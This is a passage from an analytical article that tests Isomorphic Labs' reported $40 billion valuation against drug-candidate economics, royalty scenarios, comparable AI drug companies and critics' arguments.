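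If all 20 of Isomorphic's programmes were ready for animal safety tests, and Isomorphic owned them outright, they would be worth about $1.8 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because partners own some of them and others are at an earlier stage.

The price of a company also includes the cash it holds. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion and can't have spent much of it yet. If $40 billion was a post-money valuation, investors valued the business without its cash at about $33 billion. If it was pre-money, the figure was nearer $38 billion, because only the cash left from earlier rounds would be subtracted. Even at the lower figure, investors would be paying around $31 billion for something other than cash and the current programmes.

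### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a candidate about to enter animal safety tests.

| Change | Value of one candidate ($ million) | Candidates needed for $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 440 |
| Worth $10 billion at approval instead of $5 billion | 263 | 150 |
| Phase 2 success rate of 68% instead of 34% | 236 | 170 |
| Every step takes half as long | 172 | 230 |
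| Discount rate of 5% instead of 10% | 169 | 240 |
| Phase 1 success rate of 75% instead of 54% | 139 | 290 |
| All costs fall by half | 131 | 300 |
| Worth $2.5 billion at approval instead of $5 billion | 6 | More than 6,000 |

A candidate's value depends most on what the drug is worth once approved. Because the trial costs stay the same, doubling that figure nearly triples the candidate's value, while halving it removes almost all of the value. The Phase 2 success rate has the next largest effect. A higher success rate in Phase 1, the change with the best evidence behind it, raises the value by about half. The 75% in the table is the rate Roland reported for AI-enabled drugs at small companies.

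It is hard to say whether $5 billion is a reasonable average. Suppose a drug's yearly profit rises evenly to a peak in its fifth year on the market, stays there for seven more years and then disappears as the patents expire. To be worth $5 billion at approval, that drug would need a peak profit of about $970 million a year, far more than many approved drugs ever earn.

Some drugs earn much more. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for the psoriasis drug zasocitinib when it was ready for Phase 3. With the odds and costs used here, that price makes sense only if the drug would be worth about $10 billion at approval. Zasocitinib was one of the most promising drugs of its kind, so this is closer to a ceiling than an average, but an investor who expects Isomorphic to design the best drug in each class might use a figure above the average.

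The cost assumptions are, if anything, a little pessimistic. They work out at about $3.6 billion per approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital. Rebecca Paul, Isomorphic's head of drug design, puts the whole process at up to $3 billion, as quoted by preipomedia. But the table suggests that errors in the cost assumptions matter less than errors in the sales assumptions.

Even under very favourable assumptions, the current programmes would be worth far less than $40 billion. If each drug were worth $10 billion at approval and two-thirds passed Phase 2, 20 wholly owned candidates would be worth $11.6 billion.

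### When Isomorphic keeps only a royalty

Isomorphic will not own the drugs it designs for Lilly, Novartis and its other partners. Suppose a drug's owner keeps 60% of sales as profit. If the profits are worth $5 billion at approval, the sales are worth $8.3 billion, and a 9% royalty on them is worth $750 million. Adjusted for the same odds and nine-year wait, the royalty on one candidate about to start animal tests is worth $26 million today, compared with $92 million for a candidate that Isomorphic owns. Reaching $40 billion on royalties alone would take more than 1,500 candidates.

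Upfront and milestone payments would add something, but under the Novartis terms they came to only about $20 million per target at signing.

The advantage of royalties is that the partner pays for the trials. If the drug is worth only $2.5 billion at approval, the royalty's value falls to $13 million, still twice what the candidate would be worth to an owner who had to pay for everything. A company unsure how well its drugs will sell could sensibly take royalties on some and own others outright. Isomorphic seems to be doing this, and its option to share costs in the MSD deal lets it move from a royalty towards ownership.

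### What investors pay for similar companies

Recursion is the closest comparison on the stock market. Wilder's *Recursion Pharmaceuticals (NASDAQ:RXRX) Given New $7.00 Price Target at JPMorgan Chase* (2026) put its market value at $1.8 billion on 16 November 2026, the day before Isomorphic announced its round. A $40 billion valuation is 22 times that. 林 made a similar comparison using $50 billion and put the multiple at more than 25.

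Recursion is further along than Isomorphic in several respects. It has agreed with the FDA on the design of a Phase 3 trial of REC-4881, a pill for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps, and plans to start the trial in the second half of 2027 (Griffith, 2026, *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*). It had revenue of $18.6 million in its latest reported quarter. The blogger Dubach points out that it also owns large automated laboratories, which Isomorphic lacks.

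Stock-market investors have nevertheless lost enthusiasm for it. At $2.90, Recursion's shares were 45% below their 12-month high. JPMorgan still recommended them, but that day it cut its target price from $10 to $7. Even at $7 a share, Recursion would be worth about $4.3 billion.

Insilico, which has rentosertib in Phase 3, recently made a deal with Lilly, one of Isomorphic's partners. Lilly agreed to pay $115 million upfront in a contract worth up to about $2.75 billion, 林 reports. The upfront payment is two and a half times what Lilly paid Isomorphic in 2024. This suggests that Isomorphic's partnerships are not what sets it apart from cheaper companies, though it doesn't mean that Lilly rates Insilico's technology more highly, since the contracts cover different work.

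Private investors have put large sums into other AI drug companies that have no products on the market. The American company Xaira Therapeutics launched in 2024 with $1 billion, which the market-research firm Galen Growth counts among the largest financings in the field. Chai Discovery raised $400 million in July 2026, according to Dina. Dubach gives Chai's valuation as $1.3 billion, which probably predates the July round. Anthropic reportedly paid $400 million in its own shares for the start-up Coefficient Bio, as Aguilar noted in *Isomorphic's $2 billion raise in context* (2026).

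Aguilar and a colleague at the health news site STAT also compared Isomorphic's May round with the total funding of a selection of other AI drug companies, none of which had raised as much in its entire history. Aguilar cautioned that some of them are now public or earn money from drug companies, so they have had less need of private investors. Isomorphic's November round, at $5 billion, was more than twice the size of the May round. By 林's figures, 44 Chinese AI drug companies together raised about 15.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, less than half of what Isomorphic raised in November.

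Companies that sold for around $40 billion usually had drugs on the market. AstraZeneca agreed to buy Alexion for $39 billion in 2020, when Alexion's rare-disease drugs were bringing in about $6 billion a year. Pfizer agreed to pay $43 billion for Seagen in 2023.

| Company | Price or funding | What it had in trials or on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | $40–50 billion (reported, 2026) | Nothing yet in people |
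| Recursion | $1.8 billion on the stock market (November 2026) | One drug due to enter Phase 3 in 2027 |
| Insilico | $115 million upfront from Lilly | Rentosertib in Phase 3 |
| Chai Discovery | $400 million raised (July 2026); earlier valuation of $1.3 billion | Antibody design models and a Lilly partnership |
| Xaira | $1 billion at launch (2024) | Nothing in trials at launch |
| Exscientia | $688 million merger with Recursion (2024) | Several drugs in early trials |
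| Alexion | $39 billion takeover (agreed 2020) | Five approved drugs, sales of about $6 billion a year |
| Seagen | $43 billion takeover (agreed 2023) | Four approved cancer drugs, sales of about $2 billion a year |

The two takeover prices are several years old, and a buyer of a whole company normally pays more than the stock-market price. If anything, this makes Isomorphic look more expensive by comparison. Pfizer was also paying partly for Seagen's speciality, a method of attaching cancer-killing chemicals to antibodies that could be used in further drugs. But four of Seagen's drugs had already proved effective in patients.

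Selling software would not justify the price either. Schrödinger earned about $180 million from its design software in 2024. Isomorphic might be able to charge much more for a better product, but a software business of that size would have to grow enormously to be worth $40 billion.

### The investors' case for the engine

Isomorphic's backers argue that the company is building something it can use repeatedly. They don't claim that its current drugs are worth $40 billion. Hassabis told Garfinkle in May, "We don't measure ourselves by one individual program."

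Jaderberg explained the technical side of this argument in a 2025 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*. He said most earlier AI models in drug design were "local". Researchers trained each one on measurements for a single target or family of molecules and had to start again for the next project. Isomorphic set out to build general models, which chemists can apply to any protein and almost any small molecule without retraining.

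The company pays for most of a general model once, so each additional programme costs less than the one before. Each programme's laboratory results can also improve the model for later ones. An ordinary drug company gets some of this benefit as its chemists gain experience, but it can't copy their experience the way it could copy a model.

The lead investors made much the same case in Isomorphic's November announcement. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks called drug development "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" and said Isomorphic's deep learning systems could map the path to new medicines systematically. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia described the company's work as "foundational technology". Neither gave a financial forecast. Galen Growth sees the May round as a sign that investors expect AI to turn drug discovery into an industrial process, rather than just assist the people doing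 it as it has until now.

The method used to value one drug can also give a rough estimate of how productive the engine would have to be. On the Lilly team's figures, again doubled for inflation, finding one candidate costs about $35 million, including the projects that fail along the way. A candidate worth $92 million therefore brings a gain of about $56 million. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain repeated every year for ever is worth ten times its annual amount, so each additional candidate per year adds about $560 million to the company's value. The table shows how many candidates the company would need each year to account for the $31 billion left after cash and current programmes.

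| Assumption | Candidates per year | Approved drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary odds and costs | 55 | 4.4 |
| Finding a candidate costs nothing | 34 | 2.7 |
| Phase 2 success rate doubles to 68% | 15 | 2.5 |
| Both | 13 | 2.1 |

These numbers are demanding but not absurd. A large drug company might win approval for one or two new drugs in a typical year, so Isomorphic would have to become one of the most productive drug companies in the world.

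The table is optimistic in one way, because it assumes that Isomorphic produces at the full rate from the start. If it takes five years to reach that rate, every figure rises by about 60%. The 15 candidates a year become 25, which is more than the company's total number of programmes after five years in business.

The kind of improvement the engine brings also matters. *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生* (王, 2026) suggests that investors are attracted by the chance that AI could reduce what drug companies spend on fruitless experiments. In the table, making discovery completely free cuts the required output from 55 candidates a year to 34, while doubling the Phase 2 success rate cuts it to 15. Investors who bought in at $40 billion because they expect cheaper discovery are relying on the smaller effect, though it has better evidence so far.

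The investors' case also rests on the people Isomorphic can attract. 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主，融了330亿* (2026) says investors are backing Hassabis above all. It also reports that DeepMind disbanded its original AlphaFold team in July 2026 and that some members joined Isomorphic. If progress depends on a few hundred researchers with unusual skills, a company that already employs many of them could be worth far more than its drugs.

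### "Hundreds of drugs a year"

Hassabis's aim of a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year", which Dina relayed from Bloomberg, goes well beyond anything in the table. He did not say whether he meant drugs the platform designs or drugs that reach patients, which are very different goals.

The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Two hundred approvals a year would be four times the whole industry's 2024 total. To reach that number at ordinary success rates, Isomorphic would need to send about 2,500 candidates a year into animal safety tests.

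Hassabis more likely meant designing hundreds of candidates. Two hundred a year would lead to about 16 approvals at the usual success rate, or a third of the FDA's recent annual total. That would still be far more than any company has managed, but it is at least conceivable.

The strongest argument for the price starts from this number. At ordinary odds and costs, an engine producing 200 candidates a year would be worth $113 billion. If Isomorphic took ten years to build it and produced nothing before then, it would be worth $44 billion today. If the engine also doubled the Phase 2 success rate, it would be worth $155 billion today. An investor who gave this last outcome a one-in-five chance and considered every other outcome worthless could justify paying $31 billion. Venture investors often reason this way, expecting most of their investments to disappoint and looking for the few that could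 return many times their cost.

At ordinary success rates, putting 200 candidates a year through animal and human testing would cost more than $20 billion a year once the pipeline was full. That is about what the very largest drug companies spend on all their research. At that rate, everything Isomorphic has raised would last less than five months. Partners would therefore have to pay for most of the trials, leaving Isomorphic with royalties on most of the drugs.

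The engine is worth much less if Isomorphic is paid in royalties. A royalty worth $26 million doesn't cover the usual $35 million cost of finding a candidate, so the business would depend on AI making discovery very cheap or on partners paying for it. If discovery cost Isomorphic nothing, producing 200 royalty-bearing candidates a year would be worth $51 billion if it started now, or $20 billion if it started in ten years. Higher royalty rates would help, and a company with a clearly superior engine could probably negotiate them.

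The number of drugs that can earn this much may also be limited. If 16 new drugs a year each reached a profit of $970 million, and profits were 60% of sales, Isomorphic's drugs would eventually have sales of about $260 billion a year, roughly four times Pfizer's total revenue of $64 billion in 2024. Some of the drugs would treat diseases that have no treatment now and could create new sales. Others would compete with existing medicines or with each other, and health systems would push harder for lower prices. The $5 billion average, which is the most important assumption, would be difficult to sustain.

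### The sceptics' case, and the replies

The most detailed public criticism comes from Jeffrey Reid, who co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, a group at the American drug company Regeneron that looks for drug targets in human DNA. *Only a Constellation of Stars* (Reid, 2026) disputes Isomorphic's stated mission to "solve all disease". The essay followed the $2.1 billion round in May and doesn't address the later valuation, but much of its argument applies to it.

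Reid's main objection is that success with protein structures doesn't carry over to disease. Predicting a structure is a problem in chemistry and geometry. Treating a disease also involves physiology, immunology, pharmacology and trial design, and Reid argues that abstract mathematics can't solve the problems in these fields. Isomorphic's name comes from a mathematical term for things that share the same underlying structure, and Reid uses mathematical language to object that the function leading from one problem to the other "is not even well-defined".

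Reid also places the promise in a 55-year series of similar ones from respected institutions. None delivered a cure for everything, but most led to real, more ordinary progress. Reid blames incentives, which reward a company for describing its aims in terms nobody can check, and doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. When the Regeneron centre opened in 2014, it promised only to help define drug targets and improve drug development.

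That centre is a useful benchmark for a successful platform. By May 2026 it had read the protein-coding DNA of almost three million people and supplied Regeneron with more than 40 new targets and drug programmes. One of its discoveries inspired a drug that the FDA approved in 2021 for an inherited form of high cholesterol. Reid considers this an unqualified success. Over 12 years, those targets and programmes average three or four a year, far below the 15 to 55 candidates a year that would account for Isomorphic's price. The comparison isn't exact, because the centre looks for targets and Isomorphic mostly designs molecules.

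Isomorphic's investors could accept nearly all of this and still defend what they paid. They need the company only to produce a few more approved drugs each year than a typical large drug company, not to solve all disease, and ordinary progress of the sort Reid describes can be very profitable. They could also point out that Regeneron's targets and Isomorphic's molecules would work well together, since drugs with genetic support are more likely to succeed in trials. Reid's strongest answer is probably the one about other disciplines, because the assumption that most lowers the required output is a much higher Phase 2 success rate, and physiology and immunology matter most in Phase 2.

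虎嗅网 also asks whether Isomorphic is another "big story" from an AI bubble, citing setbacks at Exscientia and Recursion, two earlier stars of the field. Exscientia was worth more than $2 billion when it went public in 2021, and three years later it agreed to the $688 million merger. Investors in both companies had also hoped for a technology that would produce one drug after another.

Jaderberg's distinction between local and general models is the natural reply, because those companies built most of their drug programmes before general models such as AlphaFold 3 existed. The distinction is fair, and the benchmark results give it some support. But Recursion also presented itself as a general platform, with experiments designed to work across many diseases, and its drugs still had to pass the same trials. Jaderberg also said in the podcast that a complete engine would need "half a dozen AlphaFolds",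 meaning about six breakthroughs of similar importance in different areas. He said that Isomorphic had already made some of them, but outsiders have seen good evidence for only one or two.

Ben Zercher, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, made a milder criticism after the May round. He told BioSpace that investors had spent two years pushing AI drug companies away from "platform promises and toward clinical specificity", meaning particular drugs with results in patients, and that Isomorphic had escaped this pressure because of Alphabet's backing and its "DeepMind halo". Other AI drug companies apparently still face that pressure. Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, reported six days after the November announcement that investors no longer wanted to back anything with an AI label and were moving their money to companies with drugs in trials.

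A reputation can be worth paying for if it reflects real ability, and DeepMind has solved problems that experts thought would take many more years. The reputation also helps Isomorphic hire good researchers and raise money cheaply, which are advantages in such a slow business. Zercher even thought the split between technology investors and the rest of the industry was probably healthy.

Isomorphic's reputation may help less when its current investors want to sell. If the company lists on the stock market, it will need buyers among the investors who now value Recursion at $1.8 billion. By then it would probably have results from human trials, and good ones might persuade those investors that it is worth far more than Recursion. If the first results are poor, they will have to value Isomorphic on its remaining cash and its 20 or so drug programmes, which would support a much lower price than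 $40 billion.
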